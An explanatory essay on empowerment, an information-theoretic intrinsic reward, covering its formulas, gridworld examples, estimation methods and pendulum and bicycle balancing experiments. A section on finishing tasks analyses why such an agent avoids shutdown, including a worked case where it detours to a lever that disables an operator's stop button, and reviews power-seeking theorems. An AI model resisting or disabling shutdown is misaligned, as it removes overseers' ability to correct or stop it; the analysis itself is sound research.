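# Why an agent driven by empowerment may not reach the goals it is given

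## What empowerment measures and what it leaves out

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, expressed in bits. It is high when the agent can bring about many different futures that it could tell apart, and zero when every action leads to the same observation. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005 as a motive for animals and robots that have no particular task, and machine-learning researchers have since trained agents to maximise it. Because the measure does not refer to any task, an agent that maximises it may have no reason to go where its designer wanted.

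### The loop, the reward and the return

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, describes an agent and its world as a loop. At each step, the agent observes the world's current state s, or as much of it as its sensors detect, and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the loop repeats. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the world. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, which can be stored as a lookup table if the world is small but is usually a neural network if it is large.

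Nothing in this description makes one state better than another. For that a designer adds an external reward, a number attached to outcomes to express the task: 1 when a robot stands on its charging station, say, and 0 everywhere else. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the designer moves the charging station, the best policy changes even though the dynamics stay the same.

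An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own interaction with the world, without reference to a task. The best-known family is curiosity, which rewards the agent for surprise or for reaching states it has rarely seen. Empowerment is also an intrinsic reward, but Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, a long introduction to the subject, that it has a different purpose. Curiosity encourages an agent to learn about its world, while empowerment ranks the states of a world whose local dynamics the agent already knows. An agent in a highly empowered state need not learn about the rest of the world.

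### Why anyone wanted a measure without a task

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* because they objected to designers having to build and adjust a new utility function for every system and task. They looked to nature for something more general and found homeostasis, the process by which organisms hold variables such as body temperature or blood sugar steady. The mechanism is general, but the set of variables to hold steady had to evolve separately for each kind of organism.

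In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out that evolution has little feedback to work with, because one wrong action can kill an animal, populations are often small, and death is a sparse and late signal. So they conjectured that there might be a utility that an individual could compute locally, from its near future alone, and that would take the same form for every species. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. More of any of these gives the individual more things it could do next. Othello players call the same idea mobility, the number of moves available to a player, and they do well to seek more of it when no other consideration decides the move.

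That last condition is easy to overlook, though it is in the title of the first paper. A third paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), offered empowerment as a guide for situations in which an organism has no strong built-in drive, with more specific tasks added on top. Salge and colleagues likewise hypothesise that organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goals. They concede that the work so far does not settle whether this is true, but the mathematics does not depend on the answer.

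### From a noisy telephone line to a formula

The formula is based on a problem about communication posed by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A sender puts a signal into a channel, and the problem is to find how much a receiver can learn about that signal from what comes out. In empowerment, the agent is both the sender and the receiver. Its actions are the signal, the world is the channel, and its later observation is what comes out.

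Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a fair draw among eight outcomes has three. The mutual information between an action A and a later observation S′ is the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from learning the other:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Someone who knows how the world works but has not seen the agent's action has uncertainty H(S′) about the outcome. Once they learn the action, any remaining uncertainty is H(S′ | A). The difference is the mutual information between the action and the outcome. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much someone who saw only the outcome could learn about the action.

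Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the line. An agent that always takes the same action transmits nothing, however good the channel, because nobody was in doubt about the action. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the signal. Empowerment in state s is exactly this capacity:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A may be a single action or a sequence of n actions, where n is the horizon, and S′ is what the agent observes at the end. If the agent has a hundred possible actions and all of them lead to the same observation, E(s) = 0. If it can reliably bring about either of two distinct observations, E(s) is one bit.

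Because E(s) is a maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions, it measures what the agent could do from state s, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compared the calculation to removing a robot's controller and studying the empty shell.

### Counting cells

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, the formula collapses into something a child could compute. Knowing the action leaves no doubt about the result, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and only H(S′) remains to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can arrange that, by choosing its actions so that each reachable observation comes up equally often. With N distinguishable observations reachable within the horizon, the result is

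E(s) = log₂ N

In a simple example, an agent on an endless square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. Klyubin and colleagues calculated that after n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. That makes 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five, so the five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step sequences, but most are redundant (left then right ends where right then left does) and don't increase empowerment.

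Walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach. In a ten-by-ten maze from the same paper, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells to 5.52 bits in the most open. Empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so these values correspond to 11 and 46 cells.

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes actions harder to infer from their results. Suppose an agent has two actions, "left" and "right", and the floor is slippery, so that one time in ten it slides the wrong way. There are still two actions and two outcomes, but knowing the action now leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about the outcome, so the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If the agent slides the wrong way half the time, the capacity is zero, because its choice of action no longer affects which outcome occurs, even though the outcomes vary as much as before. Empowerment therefore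 measures control, and it is low in a place where a great deal happens at random.

### What the agent can sense, and how far ahead it looks

Which outcomes count as different depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by placing a box on the open grid. When the box could not be moved, it blocked some paths, and the five-step empowerment of nearby cells dropped slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest (58 reachable cells instead of 61), whether or not the agent could perceive the box. When the agent could both push and perceive the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 distinguishable outcomes, because two routes to the same cell now counted as different if they left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still move the box in the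 same ways.

A designer chooses which kinds of influence count by choosing which part of the world's state (the sensed variables) to compute empowerment over. Salge and colleagues considered this useful because a designer who wants an agent to attend to its location can compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

The horizon has a similar effect. Over one step, a prisoner in a cell whose walls are a pace away in each direction is as empowered as someone standing in an open field. Over five or ten steps, the person in the field is more empowered. Over a much longer horizon, the difference can vanish again. Salge and colleagues note that with 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, the agent can reach any cell from any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and empowerment no longer ranks one above another. Empowerment needs some limits on sensing as well as action to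 rank states, because if an agent could sense its entire past, every sequence of actions would count as its own outcome and all states would again score the same.

### How to compute it

Counting cells suffices only where the world is deterministic and small. With noise, one has to find the best distribution p(a) over actions, and the standard tool is an iteration that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It starts with every action equally likely and then repeats two steps. First it scores each action by how far the action's outcomes stand out from the average outcome:

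d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

where the sum runs over outcomes and p(s′ | s) is the average over all actions at their current probabilities. Then it multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Actions with distinctive results gain weight and redundant ones lose it. The average score, Σ p(a) d(a), is the running estimate of empowerment, and the procedure stops when the estimate no longer moves.

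For example, suppose actions 1 and 2 both lead to the left room and action 3 leads to the right room. If each action has probability 1/3, the agent ends up in the left room two times in three. Actions 1 and 2 score log₂ 1.5 = 0.585, action 3 scores log₂ 3 = 1.585, and the estimate is 0.918 bits. Reweighting changes the probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Both rooms are then equally likely, every action scores 1, and the estimate is 1 bit, which is correct because the agent can reach two rooms and log₂ 2 = 1.

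Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many actions to consider. Each sequence of n steps counts as one action, so with five moves and a horizon of ten, a single state has about 9.8 million. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested problems. To maximise empowerment, the agent needs its value across the state space, and each value requires both a model of what actions lead to and a search for the actions that exert the most control. One of the paper's environments is a fast version of the survival game Crafter, with 17 actions and an observation of 1,345 numbers, which gives far too many possibilities to enumerate.

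The way round is to settle for a lower bound and let a neural network learn it. Give the agent a set of behaviours, each with a label z, and let it carry out one at random from a starting state s₀. A classifier q sees the start and some later state s₊ and tries to name the label. Averaged over many trials,

I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≥ average of log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ]

With eight equally likely behaviours and a classifier that is always certain and correct, the right-hand side is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the classifier instead gives every label a probability of 1/8, the right-hand side is zero. The gap between the two sides measures how far q is from the true probabilities. This gap cannot be negative, so the inequality holds for any classifier, and training the classifier tightens the bound. Ji and colleagues trace the approach to a 2015 method by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende, whose network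 predicted the sequence of actions from where the agent ended up.

Unlike a count of cells, a learned bound can fall short because the classifier is poor or because the agent has not yet learned to do much of what a state allows. If the shortfall differs from state to state, the ranking of states can be wrong even though each estimate is a valid bound. In continuous worlds, where position is a real number, the true value may have no upper limit when there is little noise, because an agent can in principle encode any amount of information in minute differences of position. Ji and colleagues warn that trivial behaviour can score very well, so they also check what their agents do.

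### Being in control and exerting it

So far, "empowerment" has meant the best case from a state. Much recent work optimises a slightly different quantity, and which of the two a design uses will affect how it handles goals.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum control available from a state, from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of behaviours exerts from that state. It illustrates the difference with a hiker who could take any of a dozen trails down from a mountain's summit. Walking to the summit and staying there puts the hiker in a position of control, while setting off down a chosen trail exerts that control. The summit therefore has high potential empowerment, and a well-learned repertoire of descents has high effective empowerment. The paper credits the distinction to Capdepuy's doctoral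 thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which used the word "actualized" for effective empowerment.

In symbols, let π be a policy that takes a label z as an extra input, so that each label selects one behaviour. Then

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀) under π

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

Effective empowerment describes the repertoire the agent already has, and involves no maximisation. In the earlier open grid with 61 cells in reach, an agent might have learned just two behaviours, five steps north and five steps south, and use them equally often. Its effective empowerment would be 1 bit, while the potential empowerment of its cell would still be 5.93 bits over the same five steps. We can use potential empowerment to rank states and effective empowerment to rank behaviours. Learning skills, which a later design combines with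 reward, mostly means raising effective empowerment from a fixed starting point.

An agent can also use both. It estimates the potential empowerment of states by how well its repertoire does from each of them, and a second policy takes that estimate as its intrinsic reward and travels to wherever it is highest:

π_pot = the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ E_pot(sₜ)

This has the same shape as an ordinary return, with E_pot(sₜ) standing where the external reward would be.

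These newer definitions differ from the 2005 one in two more ways. First, the original agent uses open-loop control, fixing its whole sequence of actions in advance and carrying it out without observing the results, while the newer definitions use closed-loop control, in which the agent reacts to what happens along the way. In a deterministic world that the agent knows completely, this doesn't change which states it can reach, but on the slippery floor it gives the agent more control because it can notice a slip and correct it. Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop control to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation, though they cite an example of Capdepuy's in which feedback did raise empowerment. Second, instead of using the state after exactly n steps, the newer definitions use the state at a random later moment, on average 1/(1 − γ) steps away,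 so the discount factor γ replaces the fixed horizon n.

### What the formula contains

Written out in full, for a given horizon and a given choice of sensed variables, the original definition reads

E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / Σ p(a′) p(s′ | s, a′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and observations and the inner one over actions. Two things appear on the right. One is p(a), and the maximisation disposes of it. The other is p(s′ | s, a), which the dynamics and the sensors fix between them. If one designer puts the charging station at the north end of a building and another puts it at the south end, and it affects nothing except the reward, both will compute the same empowerment for every spot in the building.

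The dynamics of the environment can still make the agent act as if it had a preference. Klyubin and colleagues observe that if a predator eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect from then on, so its empowerment drops to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore tend to avoid predators it can foresee within its horizon. It does so because a dead agent has no options, not because the formula penalises death.

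Letting the agent sense its reward would not help either. Mutual information depends on whether outcomes are distinguishable, not on what they are. If a sensor reads +10 in one place and −10 in another, the agent can tell the two readings apart, but swapping them leaves E(s) unchanged in every state. The return G is a sum of rewards, whereas the reward r does not appear in E(s).

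## Why the agent never goes to a goal in the corner of a grid

In this example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid surrounded by a wall. At each step it can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Every move succeeds, except that a move into the wall leaves the agent in place. The agent senses only its own position, and its horizon is two steps. A designer puts a charging station in one corner and wants the agent to go there.

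Because this world is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. From the centre it can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits. From a corner, the walls limit it to 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. The table lists the empowerment of each kind of cell and the average number of steps from it to a random cell.

| Position | How many | Cells within two steps | Empowerment (bits) | Shortfall from the centre (bits) | Mean steps to a random cell |
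|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 13 | 3.70 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Beside the centre | 4 | 12 | 3.58 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| Diagonal to the centre | 4 | 11 | 3.46 | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| Middle of a wall | 4 | 9 | 3.17 | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| Beside a corner | 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Corner | 4 | 6 | 2.58 | 1.12 | 4.0 |

Every cell except the centre has a neighbour with higher empowerment, so an agent that moves to the best neighbouring cell ends up in the centre. An agent that plans far ahead does the same. From a corner, the best cells it can occupy after one, two, three and four steps have 8, 11, 12 and 13 cells in reach, and one route passes through all of them in order. No other route is better at any step, so the discount factor makes no difference. Even an agent that starts on the charger in the corner leaves for the centre, where it keeps choosing "stay" because every move would lower its empowerment.

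### Changing the reward changes nothing

Moving the charger to another corner or doubling the reward for reaching it doesn't change what the agent does. The agent follows the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ E(sₜ), and since E(s) doesn't depend on the reward, that policy is the same for every reward function, though its return does depend on the reward. Suppose the charger gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on it, and γ = 0.99. An agent that starts in the centre could walk to the corner, stay there and get a return of about 96 (100 for staying on the charger forever, discounted for the four steps it takes to get there). The empowered agent gets a return of 0, so its regret is about 96.

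Salge and colleagues also concluded that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state unless that state is highly empowered. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, agree that the most empowered state is not always the goal, but they add that the two coincide in "unexpectedly many cases". If the designer picked the charger's cell at random, the agent would settle on it one time in 25, and so would an agent that always settled in one particular cell, whichever it was. Any advantage empowerment has must therefore come from designers not choosing goals at random.

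Part of this problem is common to all intrinsic rewards. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, adopt a definition in which intrinsic motivation compares pieces of information without regard to their meaning, so such a reward cannot single out a charger. A curious agent would still visit each corner once, because an unvisited cell is new to it, but an agent driven by empowerment can already compute what it could do from the corner, so it has no reason to go there.

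### Agreement, indifference and conflict

How much reward the designer has to add depends on how the goal relates to empowerment. If the charger is in the centre, where empowerment is highest, the agent takes a shortest path there without any reward.

Empowerment and the goal can also be unrelated. Suppose the designer removes the walls and joins opposite edges, so that an agent leaving on the east side comes back on the west. The agent can now reach 13 cells within two steps from any cell, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits everywhere. It has no reason to approach or avoid the charger, and where it goes depends on how its program breaks ties. Any reward for reaching the charger, however small, is enough to send it there.

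With the walls back and the charger in the corner, the goal conflicts with empowerment, and a small reward is no longer enough to draw the agent there. Similar conflicts can arise over things other than position. Many tasks require an agent to spend a budget, lock a door from the outside or glue two parts together, all of which reduce what it can do next.

### What it costs to move the agent

Suppose the designer adds the external reward to empowerment, using a trade-off weight β, the amount of reward that one bit is worth. The agent now maximises

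Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ) + β E(sₜ) ]

Each step in the centre is worth 3.70β, and each step on the charger is worth r + 2.58β. The charger is the better place to stay if

r > β (log₂ 13 − log₂ 6) ≈ 1.12β

The threshold is slightly higher for an agent that starts in the centre, because it has to pass through cells with fewer options on the way. It is 1.13β at γ = 0.99 and 1.24β at γ = 0.9. For a charger in any other cell, the threshold uses that cell's shortfall from the table instead of 1.12, so it would be only about 0.12β for a charger right beside the centre.

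The agent's behaviour changes abruptly as the reward increases. At γ = 0.99, a charger with a reward of 1.0β per step has no effect on where the agent stays, while a reward of 1.2β makes it move to the charger and stay there permanently. A designer who raises the reward gradually will therefore see no progress until the reward passes a threshold between these two values, after which the agent succeeds completely.

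The threshold also depends on the horizon, which is unrelated to the chargers. Over one step, the agent can reach 5 cells from the centre and 3 from the corner, so a goal in the corner needs a reward of 0.74β. Over three steps, the counts are 21 and 10, and the goal needs 1.07β. Over eight steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so empowerment is the same everywhere and any positive reward is enough. To set the reward correctly, the designer would have to know the empowerment of the goal and of the best alternative, which requires knowing a good deal about the floor plan.

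### Finishing means giving up every option

So far the charger has paid for every step, but many tasks end when the agent completes them. Suppose the run ends as soon as the agent reaches the corner, with a single reward R. After that no action has any effect, so empowerment is zero from then on. If the agent stays in the centre instead, it collects

3.70β (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 3.70β / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the reward R has to exceed about 370β before the agent will finish. An ordinary agent, with β = 0, would finish for any positive reward. The threshold rises with γ, from 37β at γ = 0.9 to 3,700β at γ = 0.999.

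This aversion has little to do with corners. Let the designer move the goal to the centre, where it agreed with empowerment before, and end the run on arrival. The agent now settles in one of the eight surrounding cells. From each of these it can bring about 11 outcomes, one of which is to step into the centre and end the run. Being able to finish counts as an option, but actually finishing costs the agent all the others, and R has to exceed about 346β. A longer horizon makes things worse. At eight steps the agent no longer cares where it stands, but every cell is now worth log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, and the price of finishing rises to 464β. (One of the designs described later avoids this price with bonuses that cancel out over a run.)

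The same term applies if somebody else ends the run. Switching the agent off reduces its empowerment from 3.70 bits to zero, whether or not it has done anything useful. The agent therefore has the same reason to avoid the off switch as to avoid a predator, and Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe such an agent as aiming to preserve itself. Ji and colleagues list surviving and gathering resources among the properties that theory predicts for empowered agents.

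Suppose an operator may stop the agent eight steps from now, and a lever in one corner disables the stop button. The trip from the centre to the lever and back takes eight steps and reduces the agent's discounted empowerment by 3.1 bits, while being stopped would reduce it by about 340. The agent therefore gains from the trip if the chance of being stopped exceeds roughly 0.9%. This assumes that the agent's model of the world includes the operator and the lever. If it doesn't, the agent stays in the centre until it is switched off.

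A well-known argument holds that capable AI systems will resist shutdown whatever their goals, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this argument needs substantial further premises before it supports any conclusion about catastrophe. The early part of the argument is unnecessary for an empowerment maximiser, because its objective already includes avoiding the loss of all options. It is as uncertain as for any other agent whether it could do anything to avoid being stopped, and how much harm it would do in trying.

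### Waiting for a goal that nobody has announced

The best defence of the agent is that staying in the centre is sensible if nobody knows where the charger will be. If all 25 cells are equally likely, an agent waiting in the centre will be 2.4 steps away on average and at most 4, compared with 4.0 on average and at most 8 from a corner. In the table, ranking the cells by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to a random cell, although the agent looked only two steps ahead to compute empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues found a rougher version of this relationship in their ten-by-ten maze, where cells with high empowerment tended to have a low average distance to all the others. The relationship need not hold everywhere, because Salge and colleagues point out that something just beyond the horizon can completely change the result. They also say that nobody has worked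 out in which worlds the local measure tracks the global one.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani make this defence. When reward had little weight, their agent stopped at the mouth of a tunnel, short of its goal. They interpret this as the agent avoiding full commitment to a goal that might still be replaced.

They also tested whether such caution helps. On an 18-by-18 grid, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel and a longer one went around it. An agent that maximised return took the tunnel, while one that also weighed empowerment took the longer route. After five to eight steps the goal jumped to a random cell, and each agent replanned using its own method. Averaged over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse from then on and perhaps slightly better. This is modest support for caution, because the advantage is barely visible even though the comparison starts when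 the goal moves and so leaves out any return already lost by taking the longer route.

The defence also depends on the goals being spread evenly. Suppose the charger appears in the north-east corner four times in five and in a random cell otherwise. An agent waiting in that corner is 0.8 steps away on average, compared with 3.7 for one waiting in the centre. To choose the corner, the agent would need to know which goals are likely, and E(s) does not include that information.

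More seriously, the defence only works for an agent that moves once it learns the goal. Before learning where the charger is, the empowered agent and a prudent agent awaiting instructions would both sit in the centre. If they were then told that it is in the corner, only the prudent agent would go there.

### Agents that keep options open in order to use them

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. This may seem to undermine the contrast between the empowered agent and ordinary reward-maximising agents, because it suggests that the empowered agent just does what any competent agent would do.

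Turner and colleagues measure power differently, as an agent's average ability to achieve goals. For a distribution over reward functions R, let V*_R(s) be the best expected return from state s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move at once to either of two states and stay there, its POWER approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1, because it can choose the state with the larger reward.

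"Most reward functions" has an exact meaning here as well. Take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if it wins in at least as many of these shuffles as it loses. The theorems apply to finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and to agents that follow the best possible policy. Their main conditions are these:

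- At any discount factor, action a tends to be optimal over action a′ if the futures open after a contain a copy of those open after a′, so that swapping the labels of some states turns every future of a′ into a future of a. The agent must also have no way to reach the states concerned except through these two actions or their equivalents.
- For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time (the case γ = 1), it is enough to compare the places where the agent could end up. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two share no states with the remaining outcomes that matter, agents tend to end up in the larger set.
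- It follows that, for any single state where an agent could stay for ever, agents of this second kind tend to end up somewhere else, provided there are enough alternatives.

Shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave, so by the last result, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, a video game where ghosts chase the player through a maze, dodging a nearby ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

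On the five-by-five floor, however, the same result counts against the centre. An agent can stay in any of the 25 cells indefinitely. If it maximises average reward and one cell gives more reward than any other, it ends up in that cell, which is the centre in only one shuffle out of 25. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which optimal robots tend not to idle in the middle of a room, though they may well pass through it. The centre also has little more POWER than the corner, because an agent in the corner can always walk back. Turner and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two states that an agent can step between freely differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. The corner is four steps from the centre, so at γ = 0.99 the gap is at most 0.04.

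If entering the corner ends the run, the two kinds of agent behave more alike. In the average-reward setting, where a final state keeps giving its reward forever, an optimal agent avoids the corner in 24 shuffles out of 25. In the remaining shuffle, the corner has the highest reward, so the agent goes there. A designer creates this case on purpose by rewarding the agent for completing the task. An agent driven only by empowerment avoids the corner in all 25 shuffles.

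Even an optimal agent does not pursue options for their own sake. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for most of them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Its argument depends instead on whether changing a decision rule's goal can change its choice. Suppose Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For every set of utilities that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's gives a set that makes survival best. Any rule that responds to such swaps therefore chooses survival for most of its possible goals. The paper's counterexample is a "stubborn" rule that picks the same outcome whatever goal it is given. The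 empowered agent follows such a rule when choosing between the centre and the other 24 cells.

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real AI systems. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points to extensions that cover some sub-optimal agents and agents that learn their own goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies that the theorems still make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards over time, but accepts that the underlying idea is partly right. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*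 (2026) criticises them for not arguing for this at length.

These disputes are about how often agents will seek power while pursuing their goals. An agent with a goal in the corner benefits from an open route because it may need to use that route to get there. An agent driven by empowerment keeps the same route open but has no reason to take it.

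## Balancing tasks, where the most empowered state is the goal

Balancing tasks provide the best evidence that an agent can reach a designer's goal through empowerment alone. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) simulated a pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast on a high bar, all standard tests for learning and control methods. The agents received no reward but did roughly what an engineer would have wanted.

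### A pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast

The pendulum is a rod one metre long with a motor at its pivot. It starts hanging straight down, and the usual task is to swing it upright and keep it there. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 9.8 newton-metres on the rod, but the motor can exert only 5. The motor therefore can't lift the rod directly and has to swing it back and forth to gather speed.

Every 0.2 seconds the agent chooses among five torques. It predicts the state each torque would lead to, computes that state's three-step empowerment, and picks the torque with the highest value. Three steps last 0.6 seconds and allow 5³ = 125 sequences of torques. In a continuous world almost every sequence ends somewhere slightly different, so counting distinct outcomes would give nearly every state the same score of log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to the outcomes,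 so that two sequences count as fully different only if their outcomes are far apart relative to the noise. They then ran the Arimoto–Blahut iteration, estimating each sequence's score from 200 random samples of its outcome.

The agent swung the pendulum up without detours and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also worked out the best policy for getting the pendulum upright as soon as possible, and it produced nearly the same motion.

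The bicycle travels at a constant 10 km/h and counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. After that no action has any effect, so empowerment is zero. The agent can push on the handlebar or shift the rider's weight by two centimetres. Jung and colleagues tested 143 combinations of initial lean and rate of tipping, and with three-step empowerment the bicycle stayed upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of them. In many of the other cases, no controller could have prevented a fall.

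The acrobot models a gymnast as two linked rods hanging from a bar, with a weak motor at the hips and none at the hands. Using five-step empowerment, it swung up into a handstand, where its empowerment was highest, and stayed there. This result depended partly on an action the designers added. Full torque in either direction is too crude to hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues gave the agent a third action, "balance", which they derived from the equations of motion around the handstand. Anywhere else, this action duplicates one of the other two, so it gives the agent an extra option only near the goal. It therefore raises empowerment where the designers wanted the agent to go.

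Jung and colleagues also used their knowledge of the goal to choose the agents' settings, although the agents never received a reward. For each machine, they chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour, and they report knowing no way to set the noise except by trial and error. With too little noise, every action sequence counts as different, so all states score the same, which also happens when the horizon is too long. With too much noise, the agent can't tell any of the sequences apart.

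### Why the top has more futures than the bottom

If φ is the pendulum's angle from upright, u the motor's torque and g the strength of gravity, then for this rod, ignoring a little friction, the angular acceleration is

φ″ = g sin φ + u

Near the top, gravity pulls a tilted rod further from upright, so the effect of a push keeps growing. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the rod back towards rest and undoes much of the effect. Suppose the motor applies 1 newton-metre for 0.2 seconds and then stops. After another 0.4 seconds, a rod that started at the top is 8.5 degrees from where it started and moving at 29 degrees per second. A rod that started at the bottom is 3.6 degrees away and almost motionless, because it is about to swing back.

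Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, turned this into a general result for agents whose actions are weak. In that case the response to a sequence of actions is approximately linear, and empowerment becomes

E(s) ≈ max Σ ½ log₂ (1 + ρᵢ(s) pᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = P

Here ρᵢ measures how strongly one independent direction of movement responds to the actions, relative to the noise. The agent has limited power P and chooses how much of it, pᵢ, to put into each direction. If three pushes average about 1 newton-metre each, and the noise is the same as in the pendulum experiment, the formula gives about 3.5 bits at the top and 2.0 at the bottom. Tiomkin and colleagues relate the sensitivities ρᵢ to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate.

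The designer and the agent both choose the pendulum's upright position because it is unstable, and neither needs to know the other's reasons. Engineers design controllers for this position because the pendulum won't stay there by itself. The same instability lets a weak motor produce many different futures from it, provided the motor is strong enough to correct small errors.

### Learning faster than an agent with a reward

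In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues no longer gave the agent the pendulum's dynamics. It had to learn them from experience using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits smooth functions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. To encourage exploration, the agent raised its empowerment estimates towards the maximum of 6.97 bits wherever its predictions were uncertain.

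The paper compared the empowered agent with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns a model of its world. RMAX received the task's reward, a penalty for every step away from upright. It divides the world into cells and treats any cell it hasn't visited as better than the goal, so it explores almost all of them before pursuing the goal. RMAX needed 23 episodes of 500 steps to reach its final performance with the coarsest grid, and 165 with the finest. The empowered agent needed 3, and it first reached the upright region after about 250 steps. Its final performance was somewhat worse than RMAX's (the paper gives the two levels as about 56 and 78), which is unsurprising since only RMAX was trying to reduce the penalty.

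The difference in speed is partly due to the models. A smooth model can predict the pendulum's motion in places it has never been, while an agent using a grid has to visit them. Jung and colleagues couldn't use the smooth model for RMAX's costs, because the cost is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the goal, and the model would have predicted with high confidence that it was the same there too. A fairer test would use the same model throughout and change only the objective.

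Even then, the empowered agent would have less to learn than RMAX, which has to find out where the goal is because it could be anywhere. The empowered agent just has to learn how the pendulum moves, which is enough only if the goal is at the top.

### Later work on balancing without reward

Later papers estimated empowerment with neural networks instead of enumerating every sequence of actions. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) allowed continuous torques and reported that its agent reliably swung the pendulum up. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) produced the same behaviour by using estimated empowerment as the only reward for a standard learning algorithm.

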